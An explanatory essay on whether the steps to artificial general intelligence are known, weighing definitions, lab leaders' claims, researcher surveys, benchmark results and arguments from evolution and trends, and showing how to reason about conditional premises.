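# Whether the steps to artificial general intelligence are known, and how to argue from premises that assume they will be taken

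## What it would mean to know the steps to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, from following an argument to learning an unfamiliar job. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how AGI went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for the next decade. In an interview that Mint carried in October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier that year he had said three to five.

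Nobody has published a complete account of how to get from present systems to AGI. Such an account would set out a route, meaning a particular sequence of steps. A step is an advance in method, engineering or resources that separates present systems from AGI.

Discussions of AGI tend to mix the question of whether anyone knows the steps with the question of what would follow if someone took them. Evidence about the steps comes mainly from laboratories, where researchers learn what their methods achieve and where they fail. Evidence about the consequences comes largely from economics, history and the study of institutions, and an analyst can gather it without taking a view on the engineering. Genewein and his co-authors examine AI progress beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND endorse no forecast or scenario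 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For most of their analysis they assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they say this may turn out false. A reader who thinks AGI is centuries away may find faults in either work, but pointing out that nobody knows how to build AGI does not refute them.

### Definitions that fix a result

People can say what AGI is without knowing how to build it because they usually define it by what it can do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition specifies what the finished system has to achieve, but not whether to build it from neural networks, train it on text or give it a body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since published principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present,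 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them, beginning with "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". It sets aside the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed way of telling whether a machine is conscious. It also does not require a system to rival the brain in complexity, as Mark Gubrud's original 1997 definition did, because language models had already succeeded without learning as humans do. Its scale ranks systems by performance and breadth. "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "Exceptional AGI" reaches the 99th percentile.

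Hassabis sets a wider requirement. According to Mint, he counts a machine as AGI only if it can match every human cognitive ability. The brain is the standard of comparison here, and a machine could meet it with a quite different internal organisation. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make such a comparison. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system's score in each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They don't prescribe how to build the system, and they think some features of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. Even the test is unfinished, because they find large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking)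 and social cognition.

These definitions differ in how much they require. Morris and her co-authors place OpenAI's definition at their "Exceptional" level and most of the older ones at "Competent". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that AGI be as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks, so a system with superb reasoning and poor long-term memory might meet its definition but not Hassabis's. The choice of definition also affects forecasts. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to deploy the technology as well as laboratories to create it.

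Defining AGI by its results lets two people agree that it has arrived, or suppose for the sake of argument that it has, without agreeing on how it was built. But they can't use the definition to work out how many steps remain. A system that reaches the human median in eight faculties out of ten may need one modest improvement to reach it in the other two, or several inventions.

### Four degrees of knowing a route

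"We know how to do it" can express different degrees of knowledge, four of which are worth naming. A result is *possible in principle* if no law of nature rules it out. There is a *route without known obstacles* if someone can describe a sequence of steps to the result and specialists who have looked for a barrier have found none. The route has *every step demonstrated* if teams have carried out each step separately, but never the whole sequence together. A *complete design* is a specification from which a competent team with enough money could build it and expect it to work.

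A claim that a route has no known obstacles is only as reliable as the search for them. Hassabis made such a claim about curing cancer when he told Mint, "I don't see any insurmountable obstacles currently". His years of work on the problem give the claim some weight, but it falls far short of demonstrating the steps.

A complete definition of a general agent also differs from a design that an engineer could build from. Theorists have formally described an ideal general agent, called AIXI, which achieves the highest possible average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues place it at the very end of the continuum of machine intelligence. But AIXI is incomputable, which means that no computer can run it, however large, and real systems can only approximate it.

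On 7 February 1961, a NASA committee under George Low submitted a plan for a Moon landing that needed no major technological breakthrough and met no real physiological barrier, according to the agency's official history, *Chariots for Apollo*. The committee expected a landing between 1968 and 1970. It could also quantify the main difficulty. A landing required launchers that could send 27,200 to 36,300 kilograms fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, and the Saturn C-2 rocket in NASA's budget request would manage only 7,000 to 8,000. It looked feasible to close the gap either by refueling C-2s in Earth orbit or by building a far larger rocket and flying directly.

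Most of the steps had not yet been demonstrated. No one had been in space when the committee reported; Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth nine weeks later. The cost was also uncertain. The committee estimated about $7 billion, and in April NASA's administrator, James Webb, gave Congress a range of $20 billion to $40 billion. President Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. According to a later NASA account, the agency was unsure how it could accomplish such a mission at all, let alone by the end of the decade. A study group NASA had set up that month nonetheless produced *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a development plan for a first attempt in 1967.

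Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 by a route that the Low Committee had left off its list. John Houbolt and colleagues at the Langley Research Center had described this route, lunar rendezvous, in a report for NASA (1961) dated 31 October. The main ship stays in orbit around the Moon while a small craft goes down and comes back up to meet it. The committee was therefore right that the goal was within reach, and roughly right about the date, without having identified the route that worked. One should not make too much of this example, which is famous because the landing succeeded. Some physicists in the 1950s were similarly confident about power from nuclear fusion, and engineers are still working on it.

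A cure for ageing stands lower on the scale today. A cure here means a treatment after which a person's risk of death no longer rises with age. No known law of physics forbids that. Living tissue renews itself, and the line of cells that runs from parents to children has continued for billions of years. Biologists have made several partial proposals for repairing or replacing what deteriorates, but they have not agreed on a route and cannot show that any given list of repairs would be enough. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to "cure" ageing.

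The two cases differ most in whether specialists can say, in measurable terms, what would suffice. Low's committee knew how much mass it had to launch and how far its rockets fell short, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for ageing. Researchers can at least sketch a test for AGI, but they disagree about whether present methods, given more resources, would ever produce it. Sarma's team at RAND notes that experts disagree about AGI's feasibility as well as its timing.

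### Conditional claims

People can reason about steps that nobody may ever take. For example, Maria works late and takes the last train home. Her flatmate says that if the last train does not run tonight, Maria will take a taxi. This is a conditional claim, which has the form "if A, then C". The flatmate is asserting a link between the two events, without predicting that the train will be cancelled or that Maria will take a taxi.

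His claim becomes part of an argument when a second premise is added. If the last train does not run, Maria takes a taxi; the last train does not run; so Maria takes a taxi. This argument is *valid* because its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument is *sound* if its premises are also true. If the train does run, the argument is still valid but unsound, and it gives no reason to expect a taxi. The reverse argument, that Maria took a taxi and so the train did not run, is invalid because she could have taken a taxi for another reason, such as heavy luggage.

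The same distinction determines what a writer on AGI has to defend. A writer who claims only that AGI would bring some consequence C needs evidence that AGI would lead to C, and can assume AGI for the sake of argument without believing it is coming. To conclude that C is coming because AGI is, the writer also needs evidence that AGI is coming.

Few links are as tight as "if A, then certainly C", and conditional probability expresses the looser ones. The conditional probability of C given A, written P(C|A), is how likely C is on the supposition that A is true. Where A has some chance of being true, it equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

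P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

Suppose that the last train failed to run on 5 of 100 late evenings. Maria took a taxi on 4 of those 5, and a colleague drove her home on the other. She also took a taxi on 6 evenings when the train did run. The probability that she took a taxi given that the train failed, P(C|A), is then 4/5, or 80%. The probability that she took a taxi on any given evening, P(C), is only 10%, because she took one on 10 of the 100 evenings. The probability that the train had failed given that she took a taxi, P(A|C), is 4/10, or 40%. It is easy to confuse these figures through careless wording.

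Someone who doubts A can therefore accept the conditional. Suppose the flatmate expects a strike and puts the chance of no train at 50%, while a neighbour puts it at 1%. Both can agree that Maria is 80% likely to take a taxi if there is no train, because that depends on her habits and the supply of taxis. They still disagree about the chance that there is no train and she takes a taxi, which is 40% for the flatmate and 0.8% for the neighbour.

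Elementary logic makes conditionals too easy to accept, because it counts "if A, then C" as false only when A is true and C is false. By that rule, "if the train does not run, Maria will swim home" was true on the 95 evenings out of 100 when the train ran, even though the probability that she swims home given that the train does not run is zero. Similarly, a person who is 95% sure that AGI will never come would have to be at least 95% sure that AGI would double wages, and also that it would halve them. To judge these claims properly, she has to suppose that AGI exists and then ask what would happen to wages.

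In an example from AI, Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trends last another decade, effective computing power grows by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 billion. A reader who expects the trends to end next year can still check the arithmetic and accept the conditional. Even if investment stopped growing, the researchers estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. They consider it much harder to estimate how much the extra computing power would improve AI's capabilities.

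Arguments about AGI often leave out a premise they need. For example, "AGI exists, so machines will soon do most of the work" is invalid, because a system can exist in one laboratory while firms go on as before. Sarma's group distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. They point out that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, but add that software can spread much faster. Whether AGI spreads slowly or quickly, the argument needs a premise about deployment, supported by its own evidence.

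The two questions about AGI can also be connected, because what follows from AGI may depend on how somebody reaches it. Similarly, if a snowstorm stops the last train, the taxis may not be running either, and the figure of 80% no longer applies. Genewein's team raises the possibility that advanced systems might need far more computing power than present ones. An AGI that only a few data centres could afford to run would change the economy more slowly than one that ran cheaply everywhere. An analyst studying wages or growth may not need to know the steps, but she does have to say which of these two kinds of AGI she is assuming.

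## Checking whether the steps are known in late 2026

The people who run AI laboratories disagree in public about whether anyone knows the steps to AGI, and so do their critics. Some of this disagreement disappears once a reader works out how much knowledge each speaker is claiming. Four questions help, whether the claim is that the steps are known or that they are unknown:

1. Which of the four degrees of knowledge is the speaker claiming, and about what kind of AGI? Even "nobody knows how to build it" could deny a complete design and still allow a route without known obstacles.
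2. What evidence does the speaker offer, and can outsiders check it? A working system or a published method counts for more than private confidence.
3. What does the speaker gain from being believed? An interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share it.
4. What result would refute the claim, and by when? If no result could refute it, later events cannot do much to confirm it.

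### Claims from the heads of laboratories

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). Taken at face value, he was claiming a complete design or something close to one, but the size of the claim depends on what "traditionally understood" means. Time set his statement beside OpenAI's older, economic definition of AGI. A system that lacked some human abilities could meet that definition if it could do most jobs without them.

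Altman did not publish a design. That proves little, since a company that had one would have good reason to keep it secret, but it leaves outsiders to judge by what happened next. He wrote that 2025 might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce", a prediction that is hard to test because "might" is compatible with almost any outcome. Later that month, amid rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations. This is consistent with OpenAI knowing how to build AGI, since a firm can know how to build something that it has not built. Altman also had an interest in being believed, because predictions like his help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware, as another article in Fortune (2025) pointed out that March.

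Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made predictions that are easier to check. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he expected AI models to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to reach "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two. We can check the prediction about developers in January 2027. But he forecast abilities without describing a route to them, so if he turns out to be right, that won't show that he already knew how laboratories would get there.

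Demis Hassabis claims less knowledge of the steps. At Davos he called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI and said the field might need "one or two more breakthroughs". He listed gaps in learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. Continual learning means that a system keeps updating what it knows as it works, as a new employee does. In April 2026 he told Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that researchers still had to solve continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

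Kahn reports that in January of the same year Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and by October he expected it in two to three. Much of January's list was still there in April, so the shorter forecast needs explaining. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. That progress is real evidence about planning but weaker evidence about continual learning, because an agent can finish a long task without learning anything that lasts beyond it. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

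Even so, he can consistently list unsolved problems and expect AGI by 2029, just as NASA expected to reach the Moon before it had decided how to get there. His forecast then depends on how fast research will go, which is separate from whether the steps are known. In effect, he is claiming that one or two steps are missing and that there is no known obstacle to finding them. He would be wrong about the date if 2029 ended without AGI, and about the missing steps if a laboratory completed all of them and the resulting system still fell well short.

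Ilya Sutskever thinks nobody knows the steps. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), so he knew its methods well until some months before Altman made his claim. In that interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that people were discussing systems "that we don't know how to build". He expects current work to "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks models will keep improving without becoming what he is looking for.

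Sutskever is looking for a system that can learn any job, rather than one that already knows them all. He imagines something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little. His main evidence is that models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples, and what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. When a user asks a coding model to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains. But people become reliable at mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He infers that people have some better general way of learning, which a machine could have too.

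This is a good argument that AGI is possible in principle, but it does not supply a method. When Patel pressed him for one, Sutskever said he had opinions but could not discuss them freely. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the task harder. He still expects a system of this kind in 5 to 20 years.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from its rivals, so it benefits if investors believe that the rivals' methods will stall. His prediction that they will is also hard to refute, because he gave no date for the stall and thinks AI companies could earn enormous revenue during it. Strong sales would therefore not count against his prediction. Evidence against it would be a system built with today's methods that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly and reliably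 as a capable new employee.

Altman and Sutskever could both be right, because their definitions differ. OpenAI might know how to build a system that does most paid work, by training it heavily on each kind of task, while nobody knows how to build one that learns as people do.

### The case that language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not lead to human-level AI. Hassabis and Sutskever agree with that. At Davos a year later, LeCun made the stronger claim that LLMs will never reach human-level AI and that the field needs a completely different approach.

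He bases the stronger claim on what planning requires. To plan, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions, which takes a "world model", an internal representation that connects causes with effects. He argues that LLMs cannot build one because they learn mainly from language, which is easy compared with the physical world. As evidence, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

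The lack of robots is evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. Robots could be scarce because the hardware is expensive, because there is little data on physical movement, or because LLMs cannot model the world. Only the last explanation supports LeCun. He also has a stake in the answer, since he left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that builds world models from video.

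LeCun's position is hard to test because the word "LLM" has no firm boundary. If a company trains a language model on video and on the results of its own actions, and it learns to plan, LeCun's opponents will say that an LLM succeeded. He could reply that the system was no longer an LLM. The dispute is only worth having if both sides agree beforehand on which changes would make it a new kind of system.

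An earlier sceptic, the blogger srconstantin (2017), did something like this. *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* argued that if human-level AI arrived within about a century, it would be because of a conceptual breakthrough and not merely larger and slightly modified versions of existing methods. The essay counted neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for training them, as major advances of this kind, and particular network designs, such as the convolutional networks used for images, as minor ones. Later in 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It would probably be a minor advance by the essay's standard. If so, AI has come a very long way since 2017 on minor advances and scale, but the essay's claim is still open because the result is not yet AGI.

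Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that neither current nor foreseeable generative models can reach AGI, because people do most of the work before a model begins. They choose the architecture, gather the training data and turn a messy situation into a well-structured problem, which leaves the model only fairly simple computations. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". One way to test his argument is to measure how much of the structuring people still have to do. If that amount keeps falling as the tasks get harder, his argument becomes weaker.

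### What 475 researchers answered

Most AI researchers appear to share the milder doubt, that scaling alone will not be enough. The usual evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people; 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked mainly in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reports that 76% thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

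The wording allows a respondent to answer "unlikely" whether she thinks the field needs one modest addition or has to start again. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also described the question as one about scaling up LLMs, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". The answers are good evidence against the claim that more computing power is the only step left, but they do not show that most researchers think language models are a dead end.

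The 76% probably also describes only some of the 475 respondents. AAAI let them choose which topics to answer on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns robots and other agents with bodies. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% describes roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to answer. People who work in companies and see unreleased systems were also a minority of the sample. Academics have their own stake in the question, since few universities can afford to compete on scale.

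In the same survey, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that Francesca Rossi, who led the study, favours combining symbolic techniques with neural networks and works on such a combination at IBM. There is no obvious way to measure whether a finished system is 50% symbolic, so this result is better read as doubt about neural networks than as a specification.

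The chapter on embodied AI is more hopeful. It says that nobody can yet build an agent that acts in the world with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that researchers may have some or even most of the building blocks, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles". The two findings are compatible, because one can doubt that scaling will suffice and still see no barrier to the other steps.

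The answers are also getting old, because AAAI ran the study from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and the meaning of "current approaches" has changed since. Companies used to focus mostly on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. By late 2025, Sutskever told Patel, people were saying that companies used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. If these newer methods led to AGI, the 76% could still have been right about the older ones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring 2026, but its headline results concern when AGI will arrive, not whether scaling is enough.

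### Lists of missing abilities and their record

When experts explain why current systems are not AGI, they usually list abilities that the systems lack. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues argued in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) that machines lacked key features of biological intelligence, and left open whether anyone could supply them. The AAAI panel's 2025 list included long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

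*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines ten broad abilities, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, into a single score. Each ability has equal weight, and 100% is the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total gives a fair idea of how much has changed, but it is a poor guide to how much is left to do, because a system could reach 90% before anyone had taken a step towards the tenth ability.

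Some items have come off these lists quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
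|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original 50 problems | July 2025 | best system at launch | about 5% |
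| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set of 43 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% |

The ARC Prize Foundation published the ARC-AGI-3 scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026). The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which also reports that Astra later solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026, after errors turned up in 42% of the whole benchmark, so the two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable. But errors on that scale could not explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

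These results are strong evidence against the view that systems descended from language models could not do research-level mathematics or learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. The game results are also relevant to LeCun's argument, because a player who cannot predict the effects of a move will struggle to win. But the games are much simpler than a kitchen or a busy street, so he could reasonably ask for a test in the physical world.

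Continual learning and durable memory have stayed on the lists much longer. The AAAI panel listed them in March 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories later that year, and Hassabis still described both as unsolved in April 2026. One likely reason is that they are hard to score. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer, as in mathematics and games. It is much less clear how to mark what a system has learned from six months in a job, and Burnell and colleagues found benchmarks lacking for learning, among other faculties. An ability can therefore stay on the lists because it is difficult to build or because nobody has a good way to measure progress towards it, and it is hard to tell from outside which is the case.

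### What a passed benchmark shows

Inferring an ability from a test score has the same flaw as inferring from Maria's taxi that a train was cancelled. A system that learns unfamiliar games as people do will pass ARC-AGI-3, but a system could also pass some other way. However, if someone claims that no system of a certain kind can pass a test, a single honest pass by such a system is enough to refute the claim.

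Developers can get models to pass tests in several other ways. Sutskever suspects that companies want good results at release and so design reinforcement learning with the public tests in mind, often without quite intending to. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He argues that today's models are a more extreme version of the first student.

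A developer can also fix a failure without fixing its cause. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, whose lead author, François Chollet, devised the original ARC test, describes how language models kept giving the standard answer to altered versions of a well-known puzzle. Developers then corrected the prompts that people had complained about, but small changes to the wording could make the models fail again. When a system passes a test, one can therefore check the result by changing the test in a way that would not trouble a person and seeing whether the system still passes.

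How much a pass should change one's mind depends on how likely it was without the ability. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system has a general skill at learning games. If it has the skill, it will pass a certain test 90% of the time. If it lacks the skill but has practised on many similar games, it might still pass 60% of the time. The probability that it has the skill, given that it passed, is then

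P(skill|pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

so the pass has barely moved her. If the games were so unlike anything in training that a system without the skill would pass only 10% of the time, the same result would take her from 30% to about 79%. This is why test designers keep some problems private, and why a high score soon after a new test appears is often more informative than the same score a year later. Private problems stop a developer from memorising the answers, though not from practising on problems of the same kind.

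Human tests can also mislead because they rely on the assumption that abilities come in a certain order. A person who wins a medal at the mathematical olympiad can do simple arithmetic. Rossi told Brodsky in 2025 that some models could solve olympiad problems but still failed at sums that a schoolchild could do. Examples like hers go out of date quickly, but passing a hard exam is still much better evidence that a person can do easier work than that a machine can.

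A further difficulty is that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and the foundation treats this result as the fair comparison. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which allowed it to use features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information a model has in front of it as it works. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation added that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

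The 37-point gap could support the view that AGI is coming soon, because it suggests that engineers can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, perhaps including poor memory, with fairly ordinary software and no scientific breakthrough. It could also support Roitblat's argument, since people designed the harness that made the difference. Which interpretation is better depends on whether the same harness works for other tasks. If Astra could use it for accountancy, chemistry and customer service without anyone adapting it, it would make sense to count the harness as part of the system, because most definitions of AGI concern what a system does, not which component does it. If each new task needed its own harness, people would still be supplying some of the intelligence.

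Failures need similar care, because a failed test is evidence of a missing ability only when the tester has ruled out a badly suited set-up. Someone who saw Astra score 62.7% might have concluded that it lacked an ability it could show with different software around it.

### How much of the route is known

The evidence strongly supports the claim that AGI is possible in principle. Human brains do everything the definitions require, and nobody has identified a law of nature that would prevent a machine from matching them, although some theorists argue that the problem is computationally intractable. LeCun, the most outspoken critic here, doubts one method and is trying to reach the goal by another.

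The evidence for a route without known obstacles is weaker. Such a route needs a sequence of steps that someone can describe, but the experts have mostly listed abilities. "Continual learning" names a result, as "reach the Moon" does. NASA's planners could quantify what their rockets lacked, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how much more computing power, data or research would give a model a lasting memory. The experts also disagree about obstacles. Hassabis sees one or two gaps, Sutskever thinks present methods will peter out, and LeCun thinks the main method cannot work.

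Laboratories have demonstrated some of the steps, such as research-level mathematics and learning a new game within a session, both of which could reasonably have been listed as missing abilities in early 2025. Judging by Hassabis's own list, they have not publicly demonstrated all of the steps, and no outsider has seen a complete design. A company may be keeping one secret. Altman's statement is the closest anyone has come to claiming this, but its wording is too loose to establish it.

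This verdict depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means a system that does most economically valuable work, the evidence can reasonably be read as showing a route with no known obstacles, because engineers may be able to work around a poor memory in many jobs. If AGI must have every human cognitive ability, as Hassabis requires, or learn as people do, as Sutskever requires, the evidence shows that it is possible in principle and that researchers have made some of the progress needed, but not how many steps are left.

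## Arguing that AGI can be reached without naming the steps

People often argue that AGI is coming without listing the steps to it. This is not always a mistake. NASA's planners were roughly right about the date of the Moon landing, although their list of routes left out the one that worked. But without a plan, the claim needs other support. Four common arguments rely on the human brain, trends, AI's own ability to do research, and the idea that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the way to it.

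### The brain as proof that it can be done

Human brains are physical and generally intelligent, so the laws of physics permit general intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, adds that brains are numerous and don't seem to need rare materials. He infers that people should eventually be able to reproduce the key parts of what brains do, if society and computing keep advancing.

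Evolution seems to strengthen the case, because it produced brains without any foresight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it is not extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
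4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. The trouble with the second is an observation selection effect, which means that we get the evidence only if things turned out a certain way. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would not reveal the odds of winning.

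How much this damages the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you look at your room number, which cancels the evidence from the number and leaves the odds even.

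The self-indication assumption, applied to planets, is almost enough by itself to establish that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, the universe contains far more observers like us, so our existence favours easy evolution by something like 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1. Hardly any fossil or experiment could outweigh that, and some people will take this as a reason to distrust the assumption.

Those who use only the self-sampling assumption need evidence that our existence did not guarantee. The best example is intelligence outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent, and their lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. People could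 have existed even if none of these animals were intelligent, so the animals' intelligence is evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly sophisticated brain without extraordinary luck.

The evidence has two gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so luck could have played a large part in their origin, and no other surviving species has reached the human level. The timing of evolution helps a little with the second gap. If evolution needed several very improbable steps, then on the few planets where all of them happened in time, they would tend to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. The roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees are a tiny part of Earth's 4.5 billion, so they probably contain at most one such step. The second premise is therefore weaker than it looks, but still reasonable for what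 happened after nervous systems appeared.

The argument depends more on the third premise, because evolution took place across a whole planet. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of evolution with 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, about as many as all animals have at one time. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap.

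Engineers could take shortcuts. They have electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. A believer in the third premise therefore needs some other reason to be confident in engineers, and someone who is confident enough in them doesn't need to argue from evolution at all.

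An example in nature shows that something is possible, but gives little indication of when people will be able to copy it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain to birds, which showed that heavy things could fly before people managed it. The comparison is fair, but people had watched birds for thousands of years before the first aeroplane. Likewise, the Sun shows that fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but engineers still haven't built a commercial fusion power station.

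### Following the trends

Someone who argues from trends can at least give a date for AGI. They start with a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI, and assume that it will keep growing and that systems will be AGI once it passes a certain level.

Karnofsky is trying to forecast "transformative AI", by which he mainly means AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. He compares this kind of forecast to watching a pan of water. Nothing is bubbling, but the temperature has gone from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit, and the water will boil at 212°. Similarly, in January 2020 relatively few people had COVID-19 and the world did not feel like it was in an emergency, but the growth in cases was enough for some people to foresee one.

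He looks for underlying quantities because he does not think anyone can plot how impressive AI is. Computers played chess better than any human in 1997, long before they could reliably tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. If AI matched insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might not be able to do a ten-year-old's schoolwork until just before it matched adults. One of his friends in AI research would call a result huge and another would call it minor.

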